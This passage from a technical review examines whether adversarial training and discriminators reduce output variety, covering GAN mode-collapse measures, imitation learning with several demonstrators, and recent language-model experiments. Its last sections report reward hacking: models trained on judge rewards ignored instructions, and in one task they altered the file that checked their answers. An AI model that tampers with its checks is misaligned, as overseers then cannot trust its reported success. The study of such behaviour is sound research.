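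An equivalent test for text would use demonstrations written in known proportions. For each of several hundred questions, 60 percent of the demonstrations might take one position, 30 percent a second and 10 percent a third, with each position appearing in several tones and formats. After adversarial training, the developers would sort the model's answers and compare their shares with those in the demonstrations. Written positions are harder to classify than digits, because an essay can argue for half of one position and half of another. Results from tidy artificial positions also might not hold for demonstrations by real experts.

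### The birthday test

Ordinary photographs don't come with a list of modes. Arora and Zhang got around this with the birthday paradox: in a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, a batch of about 1.2 times the square root of N has an even chance of containing a repeat. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Generate a batch of images.
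2. Have a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Have a person check whether any of those pairs are duplicates.
4. Repeat with other batches and other batch sizes, until about half of the batches contain a duplicate.

If a batch of generated images has an even chance of containing a duplicate, the square of the batch size is a rough estimate of how many different images the generator can produce. For generators trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, that batch size was about 400 faces, which suggests they could produce fewer than 160,000 different faces. For ALI, a variant that also learns to map images back to the random inputs, it was about 1,000, which suggests about a million different faces. The duplicated faces did not closely match any training photograph, so the generators weren't simply copying their training data.

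Another generator, trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, produced much less variety for some kinds than for others. Its pictures of cars and frogs repeated within about 50 images, while those of birds and ships took about 500. By the same rule, the generator could draw about 2,500 different cars and 250,000 different ships.

A single overused output can distort the estimate. If one image makes up 10 percent of the output and the rest never repeats, a batch of 20 contains a duplicate about 61 percent of the time, which would suggest only a few hundred different images. Arora and Zhang regard such unevenness as a failure in itself. The test also doesn't compare the output's proportions with those of the real data. A generator that never drew anyone with glasses would score almost as well if its other faces were varied.

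The test also requires a person to recognize duplicates. It did not work on variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator trained without a discriminator, because the faces they produced were too blurry to compare. In tests on bedroom pictures, the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern.

Lin and colleagues later ran the test on batches of 1,024 faces, with three people voting on each batch. Arora and Zhang had found that variety grew with the size of the discriminator, but the new results fit that pattern less well. With one discriminator, 42 percent of the batches contained a duplicate, which implies roughly a million different faces. With a discriminator four times as large, 86 percent did, which implies fewer than 300,000.

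When a question has many possible positions, the test needs few answers from a text model. A model with 100 equally likely positions has about a 50 percent chance of repeating one within 12 answers. The hard part is deciding when two answers state the same position. For example, one answer might support a charge on city driving with an exemption for residents, and another might support the charge with a discount for residents. If the judge merged positions like these in pairs, the 100 positions would become 50, and about nine answers would give an even chance of a repeat. The same judge therefore needs to apply the same rule to the experts' answers. When a question has only three or four positions, repeats are almost unavoidable, and it is more informative to count the share of answers that take each position.

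### Comparing shares

Richardson and Weiss (2018), in *On GANs and GMMs*, grouped the training photographs into 100, 200 or 300 bins of similar images and assigned 20,000 generated images to the nearest bin. They then tested whether each bin's share of the generated images differed from its share of the training data by more than chance would explain. The score is the fraction of bins that differ, so lower is better.

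On celebrity faces with 100 bins, held-out real photographs scored 0.12, while the adversarial generators scored between 0.42 and 0.94. A Gaussian mixture, a much simpler model that Richardson and Weiss trained by maximum likelihood, scored 0.21, but its images were blurrier.

Those generators differed from the mixture in both architecture and training. To separate the two effects, Richardson and Weiss trained the same kind of mixture model adversarially. The images became about as sharp as those of a good adversarial generator, but the likelihood of the data under the model fell sharply and the score worsened from 0.21 to 0.33 (with 300 bins, the gap was smaller, at 0.16 and 0.22). This is some of the most direct evidence from images that adversarial training itself can distort the shares. Poor coverage isn't unique to adversarial training, though, since a variational autoencoder, which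 has no discriminator, did worse than either version, at 0.78.

The score counts significant differences regardless of their size. With samples this large, a bin that holds 1 percent of the photographs counts as different if the generator's share is off by only about 0.15 percentage points. The bins also come from raw pixels, so they reflect background colour and pose as well as hats and sunglasses.

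With text, the bins would be positions, and small samples would create the opposite problem. If 10 of 100 expert answers take a minority position, the model's share would have to fall to about 3 in 100 before this test flagged the drop. Automatic grouping could also produce the wrong bins. Two essays, one for a driving charge and one against it, may share most of their vocabulary, so a program that groups texts by general similarity could put them in the same bin.

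### Separating precision from recall

Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, split the comparison into two parts. Precision measures how much of the generator's output resembles the real data, and recall measures how much of the real data the generator covers. To define them, they look for a mixture μ that the real distribution P and the generated distribution Q have in common:

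P = βμ + (1 − β) × (what the generator misses)

Q = αμ + (1 − α) × (what the generator invents)

Here α is the precision and β the recall. Different choices of μ give different pairs, so the full result is a curve.

The formulas apply directly to positions. If experts split 60/30/10 across three positions and a model splits 98/1/1, the model expresses only positions that some experts hold, so its precision can be 1. At that precision, its recall is 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61. A cruder measure of recall that only checked whether each position ever appeared would be 1.

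Sajjadi and colleagues used precision and recall to distinguish between two generators of handwritten digits with nearly equal FIDs, 32 and 29. One drew realistic digits but left out some of the ten, and the other drew all ten badly. In a controlled check, they took real images from five classes as the reference and built samples from one class, then two, and so on up to ten. Recall rose until the sample covered all five reference classes, and after that precision fell. In a version of the check on text, recall also rose as they added classes.

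A program has to decide which images are alike. Sajjadi and colleagues grouped them into 20 clusters using features from an image classifier. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) proposed a refined measure and applied it to two newer generators, StyleGAN and BigGAN. Later critics found that the refined version could still fail to detect a match between two identical distributions. A follow-up review, *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), describes their alternatives, density and coverage. Density counts how many real images have a given generated image in their neighbourhood, whereas precision records only whether any do.

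For text, recall measures only the variety that the chosen features capture, so recall based on tone and topic would not detect the loss of one side of an argument.

### Objects that generators leave out

Recall shows that something is missing but not what. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a program to label every pixel in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real scenes as one of 336 kinds of object, then compared how much area each kind took up. A generator trained on pictures of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. A bedroom generator left out people, cushions, carpets and lamps.

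They then checked whether the generator could draw the missing objects. They took real photographs containing those objects and searched for settings of the generator's later layers that would reproduce them. The full generator can't produce anything that its later layers can't, so any object missing from these reconstructions was one the generator couldn't draw. The reconstructions showed plausible scenery where the missing objects should have been, rather than badly drawn objects, which helps explain why people overlooked the problem. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, still reports the problem as a characteristic failure of these generators.

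Newer generators came closer to the real proportions. Bau and colleagues summarized the mismatch in a distance modeled on FID. The distance was 428 for the oldest of three bedroom generators, 85 for the next and 23 for the newest, StyleGAN. StyleGAN still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. All three generators were adversarial, so the improvement didn't require giving up the discriminator. The method can't detect the loss of anything outside its 336 labeled categories, and it measures each object's area rather than how objects combine.

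For essays, the labels could be considerations instead of objects. For essays on a driving charge, these might include air quality, the cost to low-income commuters, access for disabled people and trade for local shops. Comparing how often experts and the model raise each one could reveal an argument the model leaves out, even if all its essays read well. The reconstruction step is easier with a language model because it assigns an explicit probability to any text. Researchers can compute how probable an expert's actual minority answer is under the model before and after training.

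### Training a classifier on generated images

If generated images have the same distribution as real ones, a classifier trained on them should do as well on real photographs as one trained on real photographs. Ravuri and Vinyals replaced every photograph in the training set of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with a generated image of the same class. They trained a standard classifier on these images and tested it on real photographs. FID scores (lower is better) are also shown here.

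| Training images (256 × 256 pixels) | Accuracy on real photographs | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 73.1% | 2.5 |
| BigGAN-deep (adversarial) | 42.7% | 11.8 |
| VQ-VAE-2 (likelihood-based) | 54.8% | 38.1 |

The adversarial generator had a much better FID score, but a classifier trained on the other generator's images was more accurate. A classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images misclassified every real photograph in four classes, including balloons and spatulas. On CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset, classifiers trained on images from two adversarial generators reached 72 and 76 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent for PixelCNN, a likelihood-based model.

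Low accuracy can come from unrealistic details as well as from lost variety. Ravuri and Vinyals separated the two to some extent by changing only how they sampled from BigGAN-deep. Accuracy was 5.1 percent at the setting with the least variety, which beat real photographs on the Inception Score, and 42.7 percent at the best setting. High accuracy can also mislead, because a generator that had memorized its training images would match the real data exactly.

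The test also fixes the share of each class in advance, since the experimenters request the right number of balloons and spatulas. It can detect that all the balloons look alike, but not that the generator would rarely produce one if no class were requested. In an equivalent test for text, experimenters would ask a model to argue each position in turn, train a classifier on the results and test it on experts' essays. That would show whether the model can produce the range of arguments for a position on request. It would not show whether the model offers the position unprompted, which may depend on sampling settings as well as training. Lowering a language model's temperature, which makes likely words even likelier, has an effect similar to restricting BigGAN-deep's random input.

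### Remedies and how well they worked

Several remedies let the discriminator evaluate images in groups. Minibatch discrimination adds a layer that compares the images in a training batch with one another. Lin and colleagues introduced packing, in which the discriminator receives two or more images at once, all real or all generated, and classifies them as a group.

The experts split 60/30/10 among answers A, B and C, while a model that has lost C splits 60/40/0. A discriminator that receives one answer at a time can identify its source at most 55 percent of the time. Packing ten answers from the same source together raises that limit to about 83 percent, because C appears in 65 percent of the experts' groups and in none of the model's. If the model has instead lost a view that 1 percent of experts hold, groups of ten raise the limit only from 50.5 to about 55 percent.

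Unrolling, which Metz and colleagues introduced, changes the generator's update to account for how the discriminator would respond over its next few updates. This reduces the benefit of concentrating on one output. The computation needed for each training step rises in proportion to the number of discriminator updates included.

A Wasserstein loss replaces the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score whose slope must stay limited. The difference between the average scores of real and generated images then approximates the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. This was meant to give the generator a useful direction for improvement even when its images were far from the real ones.

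The table gives averages on Stacked MNIST. The effective numbers follow from the reported divergences.

| Set-up | Method | Combinations found | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard networks | No remedy | 79 | 11 |
| | Minibatch discrimination | 25 | 4 |
| | Packing, 2 images | 1,000 | 942 |
| Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | No remedy | 79 | 5 |
| | Unrolling, 10 steps | 327 | 9 |
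| | Minibatch discrimination | 264 | 36 |
| | Packing, 4 images | 667 | 164 |
| Small networks, Wasserstein loss | No other remedy | 314 | 87 |
| | Packing, 4 images | 966 | 657 |

Packing did best in all three set-ups and added very few parameters. Part of its lead over unrolling may come from longer training, since Lin and colleagues trained their models five times as long as Metz and colleagues did. The remedies were nearly tied when the discriminator was half the generator's size. The generator produced 817 combinations with unrolling, 837 with minibatch discrimination and up to 867 with packing. Minibatch discrimination gave inconsistent results, and in the first set-up it did worse than no remedy.

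Packing also helped on real photographs. In the birthday tests on batches of 1,024 faces, 42 to 100 percent of batches from the ordinary generators contained duplicates, compared with 0 to 33 percent of batches from generators with packing. Izutov (2018), in *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs*, penalized the generator when a second network couldn't recover the random input from the finished face, which discourages the generator from turning different inputs into the same face. The generator's estimated variety was three times the size of its 20,000-image training set.

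Wasserstein losses had mixed results. In the bin comparison by Richardson and Weiss, the original version did better than a standard generator on handwritten digits (0.16 against 0.41) but worse on faces and photographs of house numbers. A later version with a gradient penalty, a softer way to limit the slope, improved the score on faces to 0.42. However, the generator with the distance of 428 in the bedroom study was also of this later type.

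Packing is the easiest of these remedies to adapt to language models, if each prompt has several expert answers. Unrolling is harder because it requires gradients to pass from the discriminator back through the generator's output, and the step of choosing each word blocks them.

### Random weights and pretrained models

The adversarial generators in these studies started from random weights and learned only from one dataset, so a generator that never drew fences had probably never learned how. A language model starts adversarial training after pretraining on a wide range of text, so it can usually already state a minority view. Adversarial training may make that view rare without removing the model's ability to express it, and a direct request might still bring it out. That would be a milder loss than a generator's missing fences, but most users would never make the request.

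The policy also starts from a pretrained distribution, which the image generators lacked, and a KL penalty can keep it close to that distribution. For both reasons, a figure such as 79 combinations out of 1,000 can't be used to estimate how many views a language model would lose.

Later image results don't isolate the effect of pretraining. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) repeated the classifier test with images from a fine-tuned version of Imagen, a text-to-image model. Accuracy reached 69.2 percent, close to the 73.1 percent for real photographs. But Imagen was extensively pretrained, and it is also a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images instead of fooling a discriminator. Either difference could explain the improvement over BigGAN-deep.

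Developers still use adversarial losses to distil diffusion models, that is, to train a faster generator to imitate a slow one. The faster generator often starts from the slow model's weights, so it resembles a pretrained language model more closely than the generators of 2016 to 2019 do. It can also inherit the slow model's gaps. A test of its variety would therefore need to compare its images with both the slow model's images and real photographs, to separate inherited gaps from those the adversarial loss added.

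## Earlier experiments with text generators and with several demonstrators

Most adversarial text generators built between 2016 and 2019 had a worse combination of quality and variety than models trained in the ordinary way. Simulated agents that imitated several experts at once often learned only one or two of the experts' behaviours, or blended them into something no expert did. Both lines of work used networks far smaller than current language models, so their results are a poor guide to how current models will behave, but they still show which remedies worked. An agent that imitates experts who behave differently is also the closest older analogue of a language model that learns from experts who disagree.

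### SeqGAN

A gradient can't guide the choice of words directly, because no word lies partway between "bus" and "tram". Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, got around this by treating the generator as a policy that chooses one word at a time. The policy writes a text, receives the discriminator's score R, and moves its parameters in the direction

R × ∇ log q(text)

where q(text) is the probability the policy gave to that text. The gradient passes only through the policy's own probabilities, so it never has to cross the step of choosing a word. The discriminator could score only finished texts. To value a word in the middle of a sentence, SeqGAN completed the sentence several times from that point and averaged the scores. The generator began with maximum-likelihood training, as in supervised fine-tuning.

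Early results looked good for SeqGAN, which beat likelihood training in two tests. In the first, Yu and colleagues asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry to judge whether poems were written by humans. The experts said yes for 54 percent of SeqGAN's poems, 42 percent of those from a likelihood-trained model and 60 percent of the real ones. In the second, a network with random weights, called the oracle, generated the training data, and each model was scored on the probability the oracle assigned to its output.

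Neither test measured variety.

### Comparing models across temperatures

In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) exposed this flaw by varying the temperature. A temperature of α raises each word's probability to the power 1/α and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If a single word determined which of three positions a text took, and the positions had shares of 60/30/10, a temperature of 0.5 would change the shares to about 78/20/2. Lower temperatures usually make text more fluent but less varied.

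On the oracle test, where lower scores are better, an ordinary likelihood-trained model beat the adversarial generators once Caccia and colleagues turned its temperature down:

| Model | Oracle score |
|---|---|
| Likelihood training, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN, a later adversarial generator | 7.04 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

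At the lowest temperature, the model repeats a single sequence and gets the best score in the table. SeqGAN's apparent gain in quality could therefore have come from narrower output alone.

Comparing two models at one temperature can't rank them if one writes better text and the other writes more varied text. Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against variety, producing a curve for each. If one model's curve lies wholly above another's, it writes better text at every level of variety.

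They also tried to give adversarial training a fair chance. Most of the official programs were prone to extreme mode collapse, so they built their own generator with the best features of several and searched 300 combinations of settings. The likelihood-trained model got a sixth as many trials but still did better at every point on the curves, both on the oracle's data and on news sentences. This was true for BLEU and Self-BLEU, and for a pair of measures that use extra language models. In the first, a language model trained on real text scores the generated text, which measures quality. In the second, a language model trained on generated text scores real text, which penalizes a generator for leaving things out, much as the classifier test does for images.

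On short image captions, LeakGAN and the likelihood-trained model had identical BLEU scores for sequences of two, three, four and five words. LeakGAN's five-word Self-BLEU was 0.51, compared with 0.38 for the likelihood-trained model and 0.42 for the real captions, so its captions repeated one another more at the same measured quality. On news, SeqGAN's sentences differed from one another almost as much as real ones did (Self-BLEU of 0.27 against 0.24), but they did not resemble news (BLEU of 0.09 against 0.23).

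Another observation by Caccia and colleagues is more relevant to current practice. Their generator started from likelihood training, and its entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The best adversarial versions had long likelihood training and the smallest learning rate, so they stayed close to the likelihood-trained model. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) used different measures that combine quality and variety, and also ranked likelihood training first.

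A temperature sweep can miss lost views, because two models can have similar curves even when one has lost a view that the other kept. Raising the temperature to 2 would turn the 78/20/2 split back into 60/30/10. But no temperature can restore a position whose share is zero, or make the second position in a 98/1/1 split three times as common as the third.

Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Are GANs overkill for NLP?*, offered a theoretical reason for the poor results. Suppose the generator's last layer and the discriminator work from the same set of features, each with an adjustable weight in the generator. The derivative of forward KL with respect to a feature's weight is then

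(average of the feature in the model's text) − (average in real text)

This difference also measures how well the feature tells the two kinds of text apart. When no feature distinguishes them, every derivative is zero and the likelihood is at its maximum. In this setting, adversarial training would be harder than likelihood training but, if it converged, would produce the same model. This equivalence suggests, as Goodfellow argued for image generators, that the training procedure, not the objective, caused the loss of variety. The equivalence can fail when the model family is too restricted to fit the data.

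### Why TextGAIL did better

Three years after the temperature sweep, *TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2021) partly reversed the ranking. The researchers applied generative adversarial imitation learning to GPT-2, a broadly pretrained language model with 117 million parameters, and compared it with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. The four tasks were to write image captions, news sentences, sentences containing given words, and short-story endings.

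TextGAIL had a better quality-variety curve than the fine-tuned model on captions and on both tasks with a prompt, but the two did not differ significantly on news. Human judges preferred TextGAIL's story endings in 60.5 percent of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 23.4 percent. They had no clear preference on captions or news.

Wu and colleagues' evaluation method doesn't explain the reversal, since they adopted the temperature sweep and ran it from 0.1 to 1.0. But they sampled with a method that discards the least likely words, so the comparison provides little evidence about rare answers.

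Pretraining the generator doesn't fully explain TextGAIL's results either. It helps explain why TextGAIL did so much better than the older generators, but the baseline TextGAIL beat was also a pretrained model, GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues applied SeqGAN's method to a pretrained model, training diverged. TextGAIL also diverged without either of its two stabilizers. One was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update moves the policy. The other was human-written examples, which initially made up 30 percent of the training batch and received a fixed high reward. Wu and colleagues describe the second as similar in theory to mixing in likelihood training, so TextGAIL's success isn't due to adversarial training alone.

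The best-supported explanation for its lead over fine-tuned GPT-2 is the discriminator. An ordinary discriminator scores one text at a time. TextGAIL's compared a human text with a generated one for the same prompt and estimated which was real, and it started from RoBERTa, a pretrained model for analysing text. Wu and colleagues removed each feature in turn on the task with given words:

| Version | Quality (BLEU-2) | Variety (Distinct-2) |
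|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 15.74 | 8.66 |
| TextGAIL | 16.23 | 9.50 |
| Discriminator without pretraining | 15.14 | 9.14 |
| Discriminator that scores one text at a time | 13.72 | 8.40 |

Without the paired comparison, TextGAIL scored below fine-tuning on both quality and variety. Without pretraining in the discriminator, it no longer beat fine-tuning on quality but still beat it on variety, by a smaller margin. The smaller differences are uncertain because the full TextGAIL got a different variety score, 10.00, on the same task in the main experiment. Every version kept the generator's pretraining, so the experiment did not measure its contribution.

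Pretraining did give the discriminator some grasp of content. It picked the sensible ending of a story 79 percent of the time, though it had not been trained on that task. A discriminator without pretraining was right 51 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

The table also shows a gain in only one kind of variety. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct across the whole test set. Wu and colleagues computed it with beam search, which looks for a highly probable answer and returns the same one every time. It therefore measures pooled variety, and within-prompt variety was zero for every model in the table. TextGAIL could have repeated itself less across prompts while expressing fewer of the possible answers to each one.

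By then the field had largely moved to transformers trained to maximize likelihood. Adversarial methods have since returned as a further training stage for these models. Wulfmeier and colleagues tried adversarial imitation on T5 models, and *Adversarial Moment-Matching Distillation of Large Language Models* used an adversarial method to train a small model to imitate a larger one.

### Agents with several demonstrators

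Unlike the text experiments, the work on simulated agents examined what happens when demonstrators act differently from one another. For *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) recorded human driving in a racing simulator. In one set of 80 demonstrations, the driver overtook another car on either the left or the right. An agent trained by plain adversarial imitation passed on the right and then swerved left. Li and colleagues attributed this to the discriminator, which evaluated one moment of driving at a time. Each moment resembled something in the demonstrations, even though no demonstration contained the whole manoeuvre.

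The form of the policy may have contributed, because it drew each steering angle from a bell curve of fixed width, which can't make both left and right likely without also making straight ahead likely. A language model can split its probability between two words without choosing anything in between. It could still blend positions across a longer text, for example by opening an essay in favor of a driving charge and concluding against it. A discriminator that reads the whole essay might detect the inconsistency.

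In *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on a mix of unlabelled demonstrations of different skills. They found that the agent did not learn some of the skills at all.

InfoGAIL and the method of Hausman and colleagues use much the same remedy. The policy receives an extra input, c, which a program draws at random, and a second network, Q, tries to guess c from what the agent does. The policy earns an additional reward when the guess is good, so it pays to behave differently for different values of c. Formally, the reward raises a lower bound on the mutual information between c and the behaviour:

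average of log Q(c | behaviour) + H(c)

Here H(c) is the entropy of c, which is ln 2, or about 0.69, when c has two equally likely values. If the agent ignores c, Q can do no better than give each value a probability of one half, so the bound is at most 0. The bound reaches 0.69 if each value produces a recognizable behaviour.

The comparison by Hausman and colleagues isolates the effect of the extra reward, because the policy received c in both versions:

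| Task | Skills demonstrated | Learned without the extra reward | Learned with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm reaching for two targets | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Arm reaching for four targets | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Two-legged walker | 3 | 1 (jumping) | 3 |
| Humanoid | 3 | 1 (balancing) | 3, but weak at running backwards |

These figures apply when c takes values from a fixed list. When c could vary continuously, the agent had to discover the number of skills and reached only two of the four targets, even with the extra reward.

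InfoGAIL separated overtaking on the left from overtaking on the right. Its second network sorted moments from the human demonstrations into two groups, which matched the side of overtaking 81.9 percent of the time. Chance would give 50 percent, and a network trained on labels reached 90.8 percent. In a simpler test, InfoGAIL also separated three kinds of circular path, which plain adversarial imitation failed to do.

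InfoGAIL requires the developer to choose in advance the number of behaviours and how often each should occur. Li and colleagues made them equally frequent. Suppose experts split 60/30/10 over three positions and each value of c came to stand for one position. The model would then express each position in a third of its answers, a total variation distance of 0.27 from the experts. All three positions would still appear, but the rarest would be more than three times as common as it is among the experts.

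In *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017) avoided both decisions. Their method first trains an encoder, a network that reads a whole demonstration and summarizes it as a list of numbers, z. Adversarial training then draws a demonstration and gives its z to both the policy and the discriminator. The policy is rewarded for matching that demonstration, so imitating a different expert's behaviour earns little reward. With the best discriminator, training minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrated behaviour for each z, averaged over the demonstrations. If z identifies the behaviour, the demonstrated behaviour for each z has only one mode, so there is little variety for the policy to drop. Training also draws common behaviours more often, so the distribution of z reflects how often each behaviour was demonstrated.

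Wang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated bodies. A robot arm reached for targets well enough with the encoder and supervised training alone. For a two-legged walker, they collected 1,200 demonstrations from 60 policies with different speeds and gaits. For a humanoid, they used 250 demonstrations from six controllers with styles such as a cat-like or drunken walk. Adding adversarial training made the walker match the demonstrated speeds more closely and made the humanoid fall less often. Plain adversarial imitation on the walker blended the gaits and showed "dramatically less diversity", though the evidence was a video rather than a count.

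These tests show that an agent can produce a behaviour when someone supplies the matching z. To preserve the experts' range of behaviour in ordinary use, a language model would also have to sample z itself in the right proportions.

Roboticists sometimes want an agent to copy only part of what its experts do. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) considers experts who steer left or right around an obstacle. An agent that averages the two routes hits the obstacle, so the paper recommends reverse KL, which makes the agent settle quickly on one route. This works for the robot because either route gets it past the obstacle, but a model that settles on one side of a contested question leaves out something the experts thought important.

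### Exceptions to the pattern

In both lines of work, methods tended to preserve variety when they represented it explicitly, as with c or z, or when training began from a broad model, as with TextGAIL. There were exceptions: some methods with one of these features lost variety, and some with neither kept it.

Explicit representation was not always enough. Hausman and colleagues' agents ignored c when nothing rewarded them for using it, and agents with a continuous c found only half of the targets. Starting from a trained model was not always enough either. Caccia and colleagues' generator lost entropy even though likelihood training had already fitted it to the data, and GPT-2 diverged when trained with SeqGAN's method. Caccia and colleagues' result is the weaker exception, because their generator had learned only from the task's own text.

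de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, provide the main case of variety surviving without either condition. Their generator, ScratchGAN, had no likelihood training and no variable for selecting a kind of text. It relied on large batches, a reward for every word and restraints on the discriminator. On news and Wikipedia sentences, they found it comparable to likelihood training on measures of quality and variety.

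This is a real exception, but the measures were weak. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues showed that a simple model of five-word sequences scored almost perfectly on BLEU and Self-BLEU even though its text was very poor. ScratchGAN had a perplexity of 154 on real news, compared with 42 for the likelihood-trained model. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability a model gives to each real word, so ScratchGAN's typical probability was about 3.7 times lower. It may have given too little probability to whole kinds of sentence, or spread its probability badly within each kind. Caccia and colleagues cite the same experiments as further evidence that likelihood training works better.

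Some later work on robots also omits a behaviour variable. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) uses a Wasserstein loss and shows the discriminator several consecutive moments, so that a policy can't earn a high reward by repeating one safe fragment of a movement. Other researchers kept the variable. *Triple-GAIL* (2020) learns both to choose a skill and to perform it, and *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) assigns each demonstration a style code.

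Measurement has improved more clearly than any single remedy. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (2024) provides robot tasks with varied human demonstrations and numerical measures of how much of that variety an agent reproduces. These measures would have replaced the video that Wang and colleagues relied on.

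## Experiments on current language models that measured variety

Of the recent experiments that train a language model against a discriminator, the story-writing study by Damani and colleagues measured variety most directly, and the discriminator helped. The others mostly measured quality. An older comparison measured how much a model's outputs repeat one another's wording, but the clearest gain came from a method without a discriminator. The models had between 250 million and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, though most were much larger than the GPT-2 model in TextGAIL.

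### Story writing

Damani and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model. They fine-tuned it on 25,000 writing prompts from Reddit, each paired with a highly rated story by a person. They then continued training from that point with three different rewards:

- RLVR: 1 if an automated judge preferred the model's story to the human one, and 0 if it did not.
- Discriminator only: the discriminator's score, whatever the judge's opinion.
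- Combined: the product of the two. They call this method VARL, for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning.

A different and stronger judge, GPT-5.5, compared the finished models' stories with human ones. The combined method raised the model's win rate from 2 percent to 22 percent. RLVR did slightly better, and the discriminator alone improved the win rate only a little.

GPT-5.5 also labelled 200 stories on the fifteen style features, which include the narrator's grammatical person and the type of ending. RLVR's stories had the lowest average entropy and were the farthest from the human mix. More than half of them had an ominous tone. About 30 percent were overwritten, which was very rare in the other methods' stories. The combined method had a slightly lower win rate than RLVR, but its stories were much closer to the human ones.

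The discriminator-only model and the fine-tuned model it started from give the most informative comparison for adversarial imitation itself, because neither learned from the judge. The discriminator-only model stayed close to the human mix of features, whereas the fine-tuned model had moved away from it and often wrote stories that lost coherence and fell into repetitive loops. Caccia and colleagues found the opposite in their temperature sweeps, where likelihood training kept more variety than adversarial training. Damani and colleagues attribute the faults of fine-tuning to compounding errors, which adversarial training can correct because it scores the model's own stories.

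The measurements pool stories across prompts, so they don't directly check how much the model's stories vary within a prompt. The test set had 200 prompts and the labels cover 200 stories, which suggests one story per prompt. Training didn't check within-prompt variety directly either. Each prompt had one human story, and the discriminator's training data paired it with one of the model's eight stories, picked at random.

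The fifteen features in the evaluation also overlap with the discriminator's input. The story descriptions it received covered plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and the features include tone, plot structure, coherence, descriptiveness and originality. The features also include the narrator's person and the grammatical tense, which the instructions for the descriptions didn't ask for. Results on those two would show whether variety survives in properties missing from the discriminator's input, but they can't be recovered from an average over all fifteen.

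Entropy is also an odd measure for some features, such as coherence, because a model that writes incoherent stories half the time scores as more varied than one that always writes coherent stories. The distance from human stories avoids this problem, though it is somewhat noisy. If two sets of 200 stories came from the same distribution, chance would put them about 0.12 apart on a feature with ten equally common values and about 0.07 apart on a feature with four. Small differences in distance could therefore be due to chance, but the rise in ominous stories from 10 percent to more than half is far too large for that.

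In an ablation, Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full stories instead of descriptions. The discriminator then relied heavily on story length, so the length of the model's stories fluctuated widely during training, and the judge's reward was lower. They got the good result on variety with a discriminator that was given a particular summary of each story, so one given the full stories may not reproduce it.

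### How a judge can still remove a kind of answer

Multiplying the two rewards weakens the judge's effect on the mix but doesn't cancel it. Suppose experts write three kinds of story, A, B and C, in shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the judge approves half of the A and B stories but only a fifth of the C stories.

If a policy writes only A and B stories, in the experts' proportions, the best discriminator scores both at 0.47. Each story has a 50 percent chance of the judge's approval, so it earns 0.24 on average. A C story would get a perfect score from the discriminator, because the policy never writes one, but the judge would approve it only 20 percent of the time, so it would earn 0.20 on average. The policy therefore does better without C, even with an ideal discriminator.

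By the same reasoning, with an ideal discriminator and no KL penalty, the policy drops a kind of story if the judge approves it less than half as often as it approves the experts' stories on average. Kinds above that threshold remain, but in distorted proportions. For instance, if the judge approved 40 percent of C stories, they would make up about 8 percent of the output instead of 10. With RLVR alone, by contrast, any disadvantage with the judge is a reason to drop a kind of story completely.

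Damani and colleagues designed the product this way to put correctness first, which is sensible for programs that have to pass tests. On a contested question, though, a fixed judge's score might reflect a bias against a position, and the discriminator would only partly offset that bias.

### Bug fixes and altered tests

Matching the experts sometimes requires less variety. In the bug-fixing experiment, Damani and colleagues used 22,000 faulty Python programs with human corrections. People usually fix a bug with a small change. With RLVR, the model learned to rewrite the program from scratch, despite instructions not to. The combined method raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent, about the same level as RLVR, and the sizes of its edits closely matched the distribution for human edits.

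The discriminator-only model also learned to make small edits, but it didn't become more accurate. The discriminator had learned the style of a good correction but very little about what made it correct. Damani and colleagues suggest this is because the size of an edit is directly visible in the demonstrations, whereas correctness is only implicit.

A third experiment comes closest in these studies to testing a minority behaviour of known size. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and it could cheat by altering the file that checked its answer. Another language model, o4-mini, wrote the demonstrations and cheated in 10 percent of them. After combined training, the model solved 60 percent of the problems, up from 20 percent, and cheated in only 1 percent of its answers. With RLVR alone, it stopped doing the arithmetic and cheated almost every time.

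The policy almost stopped cheating, even though one in ten demonstrations contained it. That is a good outcome, but it isn't distribution matching. Cheating always passes the altered check, while honest attempts passed about 60 percent of the time, so with an ideal discriminator, the product reward should have led to about 14 percent cheating, somewhat above the share in the demonstrations.

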